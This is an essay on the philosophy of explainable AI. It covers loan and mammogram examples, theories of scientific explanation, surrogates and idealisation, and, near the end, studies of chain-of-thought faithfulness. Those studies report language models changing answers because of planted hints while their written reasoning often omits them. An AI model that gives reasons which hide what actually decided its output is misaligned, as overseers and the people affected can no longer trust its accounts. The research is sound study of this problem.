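Even if explanations depend on their audience, the definition from Merry and colleagues requires them to be accurate, so a convincing lie does not qualify. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that it refused her because she has moved house three times. She finds this plausible and stops asking. The model has no input for house moves, so the statement is inaccurate and is not an explanation under this definition, however satisfied she is.

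Merry and colleagues' test is weaker than their definition on this point. It requires evidence by a method that the audience accepts as adequate, and an audience can accept a bad method. If the applicant thinks a bank manager's word is adequate evidence, she has "verified" the story about house moves. Merry and colleagues compare their approach to peer review, in which different communities apply different standards, and they count readers' acceptance of the PREDICT case study as evidence that the framework works. But one of their annotations, which they drafted with generative AI and then checked by hand, puts the extra risk for ex-smokers at 15–25%. The figures they list as evidence, hazard ratios of 1.09 for women and 1.08 for men, imply about 8–9%. A reader who accepted the case study would have accepted a claim that its own evidence contradicts. PREDICT may still be explainable, since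 someone can correct the figure, but accuracy has to be a separate condition from acceptance. There is also disagreement about how strictly an explanation must be true of the model.

A lender can also mislead someone with true statements. Even with the wrong debt on file, one more year in the job would have got the applicant her loan, but telling her this makes her less likely to find the error. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025), which compares six ways of explaining a loan denial, hypothesises that people value an explanation more when the features it highlights fit what they already believed. If that is right, a lender could choose whichever true explanation the applicant was readiest to believe. The purpose condition helps only if the purpose is the applicant's, because an explanation that leaves out the debt figure fails someone who wants to contest the decision but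 may serve a lender that wants fewer complaints.

The accuracy condition does not address the other half of the objection. If the lender's applicants take a statistics course and can then follow the lender's model, the model has become explainable to them, although none of its weights has changed. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, would accept this. They define explainability as a process that produces understanding in a chosen group of people, given that group's background knowledge, and treat opacity as a matter of degree.

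Teaching people can make a model explainable to them without changing the model, just as a letter in Finnish becomes readable to someone who learns Finnish. Training has limits, since no course would enable anyone to work through 10 billion multiplications by hand. The danger is calling a model explainable without saying to whom. A lender could train two auditors, call its model "explainable", and tell applicants nothing they could understand. The definition in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* allows this unless someone names the audience first. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled this out for automated decisions by requiring an explanation that the person concerned can understand.

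Räz accepts that explanations depend partly on context, and objects only to a radical version of this idea. Context can determine which question someone is asking. But once the applicant has asked which applications close to hers would have succeeded, the answer depends on where the model switches from refusal to approval, not on her mood. In the radical version, she also decides what kind of fact may count as an answer, so an applicant who believed in astrology could accept her star sign as the explanation. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised a version of this problem against van Fraassen in 1987.

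By that standard, letting the audience determine the language and the purpose is harmless, because accuracy still depends on the model. Letting the audience choose the method of verification is riskier. One fix would be to require a method that would probably expose a false claim, whoever judges it. Räz points out that in science a community, not each individual, decides whether people can grasp an explanation. The community can be wrong, but its judgment doesn't depend on one person's mood. A regulator could do something similar for loans by testing whether a sample of applicants can use the lender's letter to find a planted error in their data.

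Even then, Räz thinks, there is a tension between making an explanation easy to understand and keeping it accurate. Suppose an expert gives the applicant a simplified account of a large network. The account may mislead her if the expert doesn't say what it leaves out, but listing every omission would overload her with the detail that the simplification was meant to spare her. He suggests that an expert could guide each layperson through the differences that matter for her goals, but admits that this would take far more resources than sending everyone the same simplified account.

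## Whether a full description of a network explains its output

Räz's worry about overload assumes that a person must be able to take in an explanation. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) reject that assumption in *What is Interpretability?*, arguing that neural networks of any size are already explainable and that people who call them unexplainable really want explanations they can understand. Their main concern is medical AI, where many people believe that more accurate models are less explainable. If doctors should trust only explainable models, that belief oddly implies that greater accuracy makes a model harder to trust.

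Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anything that fits an established theory of scientific explanation is an explanation, whether or not anyone understands it.
2. Four such theories apply to neural networks just as they apply to other phenomena.
3. Making an explanation more complex never stops it from being an explanation.
4. So even the largest network's outputs are explainable, and complexity threatens only people's understanding of them.

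### Four theories and one mammogram

One example is a network that sorts mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. It has 18 layers, and its developers trained it on 41,479 images. In tests, it agreed with experts on 87% of images when choosing only between dense and non-dense. Suppose it labels one woman's mammogram "dense".

| Theory | What counts as an explanation | Applied to the mammogram |
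|---|---|---|
| Deductive-nomological (Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim) | A valid argument from true premises, including at least one law | The weights, the network's layout, the pixel values and the rule that the most probable class wins together entail "dense" |
| Inductive-statistical (Hempel) | An argument from a statistical law and particular facts that makes the outcome probable | The training procedure and the training images make it probable that the network's labels are accurate |
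| Causal-mechanical (Wesley Salmon) | The causal processes, and the interactions between them, that led to the event | The image passes through the layers, and nodes exchange signals |
| New mechanist (several philosophers, from the 1990s on) | The parts and activities that regularly produce the phenomenon, with no gaps | Nodes and layers signal to one another, from the loading of the image to the final label |

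"Nomological" means "involving laws". In a simple deductive-nomological explanation, a steel ball moves across a table because magnets attract iron and someone has put a magnet nearby.

Unlike the other rows, the statistical row concerns why the network is usually right rather than why this image got this label. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, objects that Hempel meant his theory to explain individual facts, and that a trained network doesn't pick its labels by chance. The obvious statistical law about the mammogram is that the network is reliable, which gives the woman's doctor a reason to believe the label but doesn't explain how the network reached it. So at most three of the four theories explain the label itself.

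### Does length matter?

The deductive theory provides the strongest support for the third premise. If "dense" follows from a law L and some facts E, it also follows from E and a longer list of laws that together entail L. The argument is longer but equally valid. The lender's refusal follows from a three-term sum and a cutoff, and a refusal by a network with 10 billion weights follows in the same way from a much longer calculation. Similarly, adding parts to a mechanism does not stop it from being a mechanism.

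The premise is harder to defend for statistical explanations, because a new fact can lower the probability of the outcome. Erasmus and colleagues say that a lower probability only makes the explanation less successful. But they also say that if a gene mutation made breast cancer less likely, it could not explain a patient's cancer. They could reply that the new fact undermines the explanation because of its content, not because it adds complexity.

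Irrelevant detail is a bigger problem. Salt dissolves in water whether or not someone has cast a spell on it. Erasmus and colleagues accept that mentioning the spell makes an explanation worse, though it is still an explanation. They add that the complexity of accurate networks isn't irrelevant in this way, but some of it is irrelevant to the output for a single image. If a neuron outputs zero for the woman's mammogram, the weights on its outgoing connections make no difference to her label, yet a full description lists them all.

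Some theories of explanation exclude such detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes one by Michael Strevens, in which an explanation of a broken window includes only what made a difference to whether it broke, not what affected only how it broke. On that theory, a full list of weights is the raw material for an explanation. The new mechanists disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Carl Craver regards a famous model of the nerve impulse as a mere "mechanism sketch" because it leaves out the molecules involved, while his critics think omitting detail can improve an explanation. Whether the third premise holds therefore depends partly on which theories one starts from.

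### Interpretation as a second step

Erasmus and colleagues define *interpretation* as something one does to an explanation to produce another that is easier to understand. (Broniatowski used the word for what an output means to someone, which is a different idea.) They classify interpretations in three ways:

- **Total or partial.** A partial interpretation leaves some part of the explanation alone, usually the fact to be explained, and changes the premises or the reasoning. A total one changes everything, for example by replacing an unexplained variable *v* with "radiologically white tissue" throughout.
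- **Local or global.** One explanation is local relative to another if it covers only some of the same facts. For applicants who earn 40,000 dollars and have two years in their jobs, the lender's formula shrinks to 10 − 3 × debt, with debt in units of 10,000 dollars. Such an applicant gets a loan if she owes no more than about 16,700 dollars.
- **By approximation or by isomorphism.** An approximation replaces the network with a surrogate. An isomorphic interpretation keeps the same structure but puts it in a more familiar form.

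LIME's explanations are local and approximate. A small decision tree that approximates a network is easy to read but inaccurate, because a tree usually has to be very large to imitate a useful network closely.

The separation of explanation from understanding rests on a view common among philosophers of understanding, that to understand something one must have an explanation of it and also grasp that explanation. It follows that someone can have an explanation without understanding it. But it doesn't follow that a list nobody could ever take in is an explanation, as the first premise requires. Räz denies that it is, saying that citing the entire history behind an output, including the model, the training process and the data, would not be an explanation because nobody could grasp it.

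As with Rudin's and Broniatowski's labels, the disagreement is over a word, and each usage should be judged by how useful it is. If every network is explainable, a hospital can't use explainability to choose between two of them. It would have to compare how interpretable they are, which depends on the user, as Erasmus and colleagues accept.

### Páez's objections

Páez thinks the claim that networks are explainable is trivial if "explanation" means whatever actually produced the output, known or unknown, and false if it means that someone can always write down a true account of what produced it. Erasmus and colleagues mean the written account, so they and Páez disagree about whether one is available.

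Hempel required laws to be general, and excluded statements that only summarize a finite number of particular facts. Páez argues that a description of a trained network is such a summary, since it lists the weights of one custom-made object. This seems right as a reading of Hempel, but we can repair the deduction by moving the weights to the list of particular facts. The general premise is then a statement of what a network with this layout computes for any weights and any image. It mentions no particular network and has no exceptions, although it is mathematics and not a law of nature. *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* notes that most philosophers apply theories of scientific explanation to these models and leave their mathematical character aside. Hempel's theory may therefore be a poor fit, but that doesn't show that the deduction explains nothing.

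Páez adds that the effect of one input on a network's output depends on all the other inputs, so it is hard to say what any weight means in terms of the original image. That is true, but Erasmus and colleagues would call it a problem of understanding rather than explanation.

His objection to the causal theories is similar to the one about laws. He regards talk of causes in a network as an analogy because the signals between nodes are numbers, not physical marks. That is fair for a function written on paper. But when a hospital's computer labels a mammogram, the computation is a physical process, and engineers design chips so that their electrical states correspond to the numbers in the calculation. He doubts that anyone could match the states to the numbers. That seems too pessimistic, though doing so would hardly help a radiologist.

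According to Páez, all four theories explain single facts or events, so they don't fit whole models, which people often want explained. He compares a model to a law of nature because it covers infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in 1948 that they could not say how to explain laws.

This is hard to reconcile with his claim that a trained model contains nothing general. He could reply that the function is general and the list of weights is particular, but then the function can serve as the general premise in an explanation of a single output. It is also doubtful that all four theories are limited to single events, because protein synthesis, a standard example of a mechanism, happens in cells all the time.

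Still, the objection shows that the formula can't answer every question. If someone asks why the lender's model scores applicants as it does, the formula can't be the answer, because it is what she wants explained. Räz suggests classifying explanations by what does the explaining (the explanans) as well as by what is explained (the explanandum). Here the explanans may have to include the training procedure.

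Páez also claims that nobody can check which weights a network used, so nobody can know that an explanation citing them is true. He relies on a textbook definition by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, who call a model identifiable if a large enough training set can rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Deep networks usually are not identifiable, partly because swapping neurons produces an equivalent network.

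But the definition concerns working backwards from data to weights. Suppose every borrower in the lender's training data owed exactly half their income. Weights of 2 for income and −3 for debt would then give the same scores as weights of 1 and −1. With an income of 40,000 dollars and a debt of 20,000, counted in tens of thousands, 8 − 6 and 4 − 2 both equal 2. No number of such loans could show which pair of weights the model has, but the lender can open the file and read that they are 2 and −3.

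Anyone who has a network's file can read its weights, and can run the network again and record what every neuron does. Mistaking the network for an equivalent one with the same neurons in a different order would not invalidate an explanation of the output. Páez seems to have confused inferring the weights with reading them.

His claim does hold for people without the file, such as an applicant who sees only her score. Researchers can read a weight without knowing what it does, so they may still be unable to single out one account of how a network works internally. Páez concludes that the field should drop the word "explanation" and aim for understanding.

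### Explanations as answers to what-if questions

A theory by the philosopher James Woodward avoids several of these difficulties. Erasmus and colleagues set it aside because Woodward wants explanations to be deeper or more satisfying, which they think is irrelevant to whether something is explainable. Páez thinks Woodward's theory would have suited networks better than the four they chose, because it doesn't require physical laws or mechanisms.

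An *intervention* changes one variable from outside, in such a way that it can affect the outcome only through that variable. X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. To explain why Y has the value y, one gives the actual value of X and a generalisation that links X to Y. Woodward sets three conditions:

1. The explanation, and the statement it explains, are at least approximately true.
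2. The generalisation gives y for the actual value of X.
3. For at least one other value that an intervention could give X, the generalisation correctly gives a different value of Y.

The generalisation need not hold everywhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it stretches can explain the spring's force, even though the rule fails once the spring breaks.

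In *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, Buijsman (2022) treats an algorithm's inputs as the causes of its output, regardless of what causes what outside the algorithm. For example, a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but if a program calculates the height from the shadow's length, the shadow's length explains the program's output.

His first formal version requires a rule that comes within some margin of the algorithm's output for the actual input and for at least one other input with a different output. This is slightly too weak. With a margin of half a point, the rule "every applicant scores 4.5" passes, because it is close enough for both an applicant who scores 4 and one who scores 5. The definition should also require the rule to give different answers for the two, as Woodward's third condition does.

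Most counterfactual explanations in AI present a single case in which the outcome differs, as Buijsman (2023) points out in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* This theory also requires a rule. In one real example, an image classifier labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but got it right when the shovel was red or blue. Learning that a red shovel would have changed the label is baffling on its own, but it makes sense if the classifier tends to label mostly yellow pictures as bananas. Buijsman also cites a user study in which people who saw only counterfactual cases did no better than people who saw no explanation. Those who saw rules were better at identifying the deciding factor, though not at predicting what the system would do next.

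A full description of a network and the lender's lookup table both meet Woodward's conditions easily, since each gives the right output for every input. Buijsman accepts that such a rule is an explanation but thinks it is a shallow one. He thinks deeper explanations use more abstract variables, such as "mostly yellow" instead of a list of pixels. Some critics argue that Woodward's theory instead favours low-level detail, because more of it lets us answer more what-if questions. If they are right, the full list of weights would count as a better explanation than any summary, so the theory needs a separate reason to prefer abstraction.

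### Changing the inputs, the weights or the world

In the lender's case, one can change an input, such as the debt entered on the applicant's form, or a weight. If the penalty for debt were two points instead of three, she would score 8 − 4 + 2 = 6 and get the loan, so an auditor could say that the penalty was decisive.

One can instead change something in the *world*. Suppose she takes a new job that pays 50,000 dollars. Changing only the income on the form gives 10 − 6 + 2 = 6, which is enough. But a new job also resets her tenure to zero, so her real score would be 10 − 6 + 0 = 4, and the lender would refuse her again. Changing jobs affects the score through tenure as well as income, so it is not an intervention on income alone. An applicant who wants a loan has to take this into account, even though someone who only wants to know how the model works can ignore it.

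Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that researchers in explainable AI keep disagreeing because they have ignored causes. He sorts their work into six questions: what explains the distribution of the data, what factors generate it, how a model turns inputs into outputs, how its internal mechanisms work, why it made a particular decision, and why the decision would differ for another input. He offers proofs that the true *structural causal model* is both sufficient and necessary for answering all six. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, showing how that variable depends on its direct causes, together with the probabilities of any outside influences.

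The proofs establish less than they seem to. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, so having the true model is unsurprisingly sufficient. He also assumes that any two different causal models give different answers to at least one of the six questions, and necessity follows almost immediately. He denies that this is a tautology and compares the true causal model to another ideal, the Bayes optimal classifier. But that classifier is ideal by an independent standard, because it makes the fewest possible errors, while the causal model is ideal only by a standard defined in terms of the model itself.

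It is also unclear which causal model Karimi means. His theorem on sufficiency refers to the process that generated the data, which in the lender's case includes why borrowers default. Someone could know all of that and still not know that the lender's model subtracts three points for debt. Elsewhere, Karimi says that questions about a model's internals concern the model's own causal structure. A network's file already contains that structure, but he concedes that people can't follow billions of low-level parts without grouping them into larger ones. So for questions about the network, the true causal model is easy to get but isn't enough.

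Karimi's paper is more convincing on advice to applicants. The job example shows that a method that treats income and tenure as independent can give bad advice, and only facts about the world can correct it. Karimi accepts that explanations based on correlations may be good enough for spotting patterns or biases.

### Several notions side by side

Some explanations of networks don't seem to be causal, because they are theorems and nobody can intervene on a theorem. For example, mathematicians have proved that large enough networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. Räz regards such results as explaining how networks could possibly represent so many patterns, but not how training actually finds the right weights.

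He therefore thinks that explanations in machine learning come in several kinds and that no single definition will cover them all. An earlier proposal, *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021), sorts them into four types, according to whether they are mechanistic or social and particular or general.

Räz cautions that philosophers have no agreed theory of scientific explanation, so showing that an account of a network fits one of the candidates does not show that it is a good explanation. Fitting the deductive-nomological theory is especially weak evidence, because philosophers know of many arguments that have the right form and explain badly. Räz adds that although science uses many kinds of explanation, machine learning is not science and may not need the same variety, so one has to argue for each kind on its merits.

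The danger is that anything could then count as an explanation. Räz hopes to avoid this with a limited set of reasonable requests, a limited set of acceptable answers to each, and a clear account of why those answers explain. If an engineer asks whether "dense" follows from this mammogram and these weights, the full description would be an acceptable answer, and a summary would not. A radiologist who asks what in the image led to the label would need a summary instead. Räz admits that nobody has yet drawn up such a list of requests and answers.

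## Whether an explanation must be true of the model

An explanation that matches the network exactly will be as complicated as the network, so any simpler summary given to the radiologist will apparently be false somewhere.

Rudin writes that "explanations must be wrong," and by "explanation" she means a surrogate for a black box. She argues that if an explanation matched the black box completely, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original.

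### Partial truths and false surrogates

Her argument doesn't cover every simple statement about a model. Suppose the lender uses a large network, which approves the refused applicant when someone reruns it on her form with 10,000 dollars less debt. Then it is true that she would have got the loan if the form had listed that much less debt. This statement doesn't equal the network, because it concerns only two of the possible applications.

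Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, make an argument similar to Rudin's. They argue that an interpretation approximates a model's reasoning and so loses information. They conclude from the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole holds at least two) that the interpretation must deviate from the reasoning for some inputs. But the principle shows only that different pieces of reasoning must share an interpretation, and a shared interpretation can be true of each of them. For example, "her debt lowered her score" could be true of many refusals that differ in every other respect.

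A surrogate is more likely to be wrong, because it gives an output for every application it covers. A straight-line formula can't match a curved function everywhere, so some of its outputs will be wrong. But the lender can state the error along with the formula, for example that the formula comes within half a point of the network's score for 95% of applications like hers, and that whole statement can be true. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, calls this "bounded factivity", meaning truth within limits that the explanation states.

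Rudin also objects that a surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so nobody can trust it. The lender could catch those cases by running both models on the same application and discarding the explanation whenever the outputs differ. It is harder to catch a surrogate that reaches the same output as the original for a different reason. Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could reproduce most of the predictions with a rule about race, even though race is not an input to the model.

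An explanation can also be true of the model without explaining its prediction. Rudin shows heat maps of the regions a classifier relied on in one photograph of a dog. The map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both may accurately show where the evidence came from, but neither helps anyone see why the classifier chose one label over the other.

### Rudin's recommendation

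Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which provide their own explanations. She denies that this usually reduces accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but because her team could interpret the results, they were able to correct the data and improve the predictions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) even doubts that a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box.

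Some of her reasons, such as the risk of typing errors, are unrelated to false explanations. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries that COMPAS needs, a 130-item survey has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.99^130) of containing at least one error. A three-rule list needs far fewer entries, so there is less to mistype.

So the recommendation does not depend on the claim that explanations must be wrong. If a short rule list predicts as well as a network, a court has good reason to prefer the list, even if someone could explain the network truthfully. The recommendation helps less with tasks such as translation or image recognition, where no such list exists. Jacovi and Goldberg add that "inherently interpretable" is itself a claim that needs checking. Researchers once considered attention mechanisms, which weight the words in a text, inherently interpretable, but later experiments cast doubt on whether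 the weights reflect the model's reasoning.

### False models that explain

*Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (Fleisher, 2022) defends surrogates even when they are false. Fleisher reconstructs the case against them, which he calls the rationalisation objection, from three premises: surrogates compute a different function from the original model, they sometimes give different outputs, and anything with both defects probably provides no significant understanding. He rejects only the last premise, because scientific models that provide understanding often have both defects.

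His main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T (R is a constant). The law treats molecules as taking up negligible space and not attracting one another, which isn't true of any real molecules. Yet the law is roughly right for many gases, and a student who learns it understands something new about why a gas expands when heated. Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an *idealisation*.

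Fleisher lists three signs that a falsehood is an idealisation and not just a mistake:

- **It simplifies.** People can work with the gas law more easily than with equations that include the forces between molecules.
- **It flags what doesn't matter.** Setting those forces to zero tells a competent user that they make little difference here.
- **It isolates one causal pattern.** A model of why vampire bats share food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are wildly false, but they remove complications that would hide how sharing pays off in the long run.

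He finds all three in the simple formulas that LIME produces. They are easy to calculate, give unimportant features a weight of zero, and focus on small changes, which an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

The comparison is weakest on flagging. A physicist knows that molecules interact, so she recognises the zero as a deliberate falsehood. An applicant who sees a chart with no bar for job tenure lacks that kind of knowledge, and will probably conclude that the network ignored her tenure. Fleisher also accepts that LIME can disagree with SHAP, another common feature attribution method, about which features mattered most for the same output. He argues only that surrogates can provide understanding in principle, not that today's methods usually do.

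He is stricter about the reasons a lender owes an applicant. The lender may tell her that her income was too low only if low income caused the decision.

### Telling an idealisation from a rationalisation

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares the gas law with an idealisation that failed. In 2021 the Dutch health institute modelled nitrogen pollution, and to save computation it assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travels much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later dropped the assumption. The gas law also relies on a falsehood, that molecules exert no forces on each other, but those forces hardly affect pressure in a thin, hot gas. The distance that road pollution travels, however, greatly affects how much of the pollution is attributed to each source.

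Sullivan adopts Strevens's theory of idealisation, on which a model may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. She turns this into tests for surrogates. One test, *map*, requires the surrogate e to give the same output as the black box b for every input, e(x) = b(x). She reports that in one comparison even the best feature-importance method only approached 85% agreement. Rudin's surrogate for rearrest shows that map is also too weak, because a rule about race could pass the test.

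Her *elimination* test is about reasons instead. Removing any of the features the explanation treats as irrelevant must not change the black box's decision. The rule about race fails because it treats age and criminal history as irrelevant, and removing them would change many predictions. Sullivan knows of no experiment that applies this test, but Jacovi and Goldberg describe a similar test in which researchers delete the words an explanation ranks lowest and check that the output stays the same.

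Elimination can still mislead. In the three-weight model, the applicant scored 8 − 6 + 2 = 4 against a cutoff of 5. Suppose that removing a feature means setting its points to zero. She then scores 2 without tenure, −4 without income and −6 without either. The lender refuses her every time, so an explanation that lists only her debt passes. But one more year in the job would have got her the loan, so tenure is relevant to someone who wants to reapply. Whether a distortion is harmless depends on the question, so Sullivan begins her evaluation with the purpose of the explanation. She ends it with the people who receive it, because a sound idealisation can still mislead someone who doesn't know where it departs from the truth.

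### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties that researchers often treat as one. An explanation is *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and *plausible* to the extent that people find it convincing.

Fleisher describes an image classifier that seemed good at distinguishing wolves from huskies, until LIME showed that it was relying on snow in the background. If it labels a photograph "wolf", the explanation "because there is snow behind the animal" is faithful but not plausible, since snow is a poor reason to call anything a wolf. The explanation "because of its long muzzle and narrow eyes" is plausible but unfaithful, and it hides the fault that the faithful explanation reveals. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome for a judge who relies on it in deciding someone's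 case.

They conclude that nobody should measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation seems. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and to say for which models, tasks and kinds of input a method is faithful enough to use. Measuring the degree is difficult. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models.

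### Understanding as an ability

One could avoid the question of truth by asking what an explanation enables people to do. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez notes a standard objection: if explanations needn't be true, Ptolemy's astronomy, with the sun circling the earth, would count as an explanation. He responds by making understanding the goal instead. Some philosophers hold that understanding requires only the central claims to be true. Catherine Elgin goes further and calls the idealisations that help people understand "felicitous falsehoods".

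In his later paper, Páez treats understanding as success in using a system. Someone understands the lender's network if she can work out what it would do with a different application, or can fix it, improve it or exploit its weaknesses. A surrogate need only be "true enough" to support these abilities. An advantage of this account is that researchers can test it. In one study he cites, maps of the important regions in an image did very little to help people predict a network's output for new images.

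An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) evaluates explanations by how much they improve decisions, and finds that explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive hotel reviews. That is a good reason to provide them, but it doesn't show that they are faithful.

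What-if questions are a better test, because a user of the imaginary system could not say which word, if deleted, would change its answer. But this test brings back much of the truth requirement, since the user's what-if answers have to be correct. Páez resists that conclusion, arguing that many counterfactual claims are impossible to verify. This is a fair point about the climate or the economy, but anyone with access to the lender's network can check such a claim by editing the form and running the network again.

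His main example also supports Rudin's position more than his own. He presents a set of short decision lists for predicting strokes as surrogates, but Rudin and her colleagues built them from patient data as interpretable models that make the predictions directly, without a black box.

### Language models' written reasoning

Language models can produce explanations of themselves. Many write a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. These steps are often convincing, but it is an open question whether they are faithful, meaning that they accurately describe how the model reaches its answer.

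Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is true of it by adding a hint to a question, seeing whether the answer changes, and checking whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the method to a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, in which models followed biased prompts without mentioning the bias. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mentioned such cues more often than ordinary models, which rarely did. Later in 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. Both models have since been superseded.

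Young tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Each model answered every question without a hint.
2. It answered again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint, for instance, attributed that option to a Stanford professor.
3. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option. The five hints that added text did this 10,276 times. (The sixth only reordered the options.)
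4. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the written reasoning relied on the hint. A second classifier searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged (Claude's judgment) | Hint acknowledged (second classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
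| A professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The rates for individual models, as judged by Claude, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice the earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit.

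The exact percentages are uncertain. The two classifiers differ most on the hint that gives the professor's opinion, probably because reasoning can mention his opinion without relying on it. Young also ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance. Chance changes would distort the percentage most for the claim about an earlier conversation, which changed the fewest answers.

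A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that they were prompted to select an option, not to justify it. Either way, someone who sees only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

Other tests change the reasoning instead of the question. In an example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a researcher alters a step so that a shopper buys seven more apples instead of three. If the model carries the new total forward, it is using the written step. If it gives the old total without comment, the step apparently did not affect the answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared runs in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question. The reasoning in those runs was 96% as similar as the reasoning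 in runs that gave the same answer, so it can hardly account for the change in the answer.

*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies a test close to Páez's what-if test, which checks whether a reader of the reasoning can predict the model's answer to a changed question. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues instead translate the model's internal activity into words as it writes, and train a classifier to detect from those words where the reasoning becomes unfaithful.

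### Whether self-explanations should count

Suppose a loan officer asks a language model to assess an applicant's file, which contains a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model recommends refusal and writes that the applicant's debt is high for her income. When someone deletes the note and reruns the model, it recommends approval. The statement about her debt may be true, and the debt may have contributed to the first recommendation, but the explanation leaves out the note, which was decisive.

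To exclude this explanation, a definition has to require that the stated reasons made a difference to the output, and that the explanation leaves out nothing that would change the answer to the question asked. A definition that accepted whatever reasons a model gives would not exclude it, nor would one that only required each sentence to be true of the applicant.

Oh points out that human experts also give reasons after the fact, and that people trust them even though these reasons often don't match how they decided. But an expert's track record is a reason to believe her verdicts, not her account of how she reached them, and the same is true of a model.

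Rejecting self-explanations altogether would be too strict, since the models in Young's study acknowledged most of the hints that changed their answers. Self-explanations can count as claims that someone still has to test for the particular kind of influence at issue. A model's overall acknowledgment rate is a poor guide to how it handles a particular kind. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest overall rate in the study, 84.9%, but acknowledged only 16.7% of the influential hints about an earlier conversation.

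How much testing an explanation needs depends on how it will be used. A company monitoring thousands of conversations for misconduct can benefit from reasoning that is only usually faithful. An applicant contesting a loan refusal needs to know whether the stated reason was the real one in her case, so the lender should at least change the information that the reason cites and rerun the model on her file.

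## Explanations as summary statistics of a function

A lender can rerun the model to test whether debt decided a loan refusal. An importance score of 0.4 for debt is harder to test, because someone must first specify what the score measures. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, complain that researchers who invent explanation methods often skip this step. They propose treating explanations as statisticians treat a mean or a median, as summaries of something too large to take in whole.

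### Statistics and the questions they answer

A *statistic of a function* takes a function f, a probability distribution D over inputs, and one input x, and returns a short list of numbers, F(f, D, x). For the lender, f is the model, D describes how often each kind of application occurs, and x is the refused applicant's form. F reduces the model's scores for all possible applications to a few numbers, just as a mean reduces thousands of incomes to one.

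LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all fit this definition. (Some methods for neural networks need the weights as well as the function, so they may give different explanations for two networks that always give the same outputs.) But so do a model's error rate and a procedure that returns 7 for every model. Bordt and colleagues accept this, but think someone must separately establish whether a statistic is faithful or useful.

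They therefore add the condition that a statistic must have an *interpretation*, which means that it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. (Broniatowski uses the word differently, as do Erasmus and colleagues.) An error rate has an interpretation, because if it is low, the model will probably label the next case correctly. People can misread even a statistic that has an interpretation, and they are likely to do worse with a number that has no settled meaning. For example, scientists sometimes take a p-value for the probability that some hypothesis is true, when it is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the hypothesis is true.

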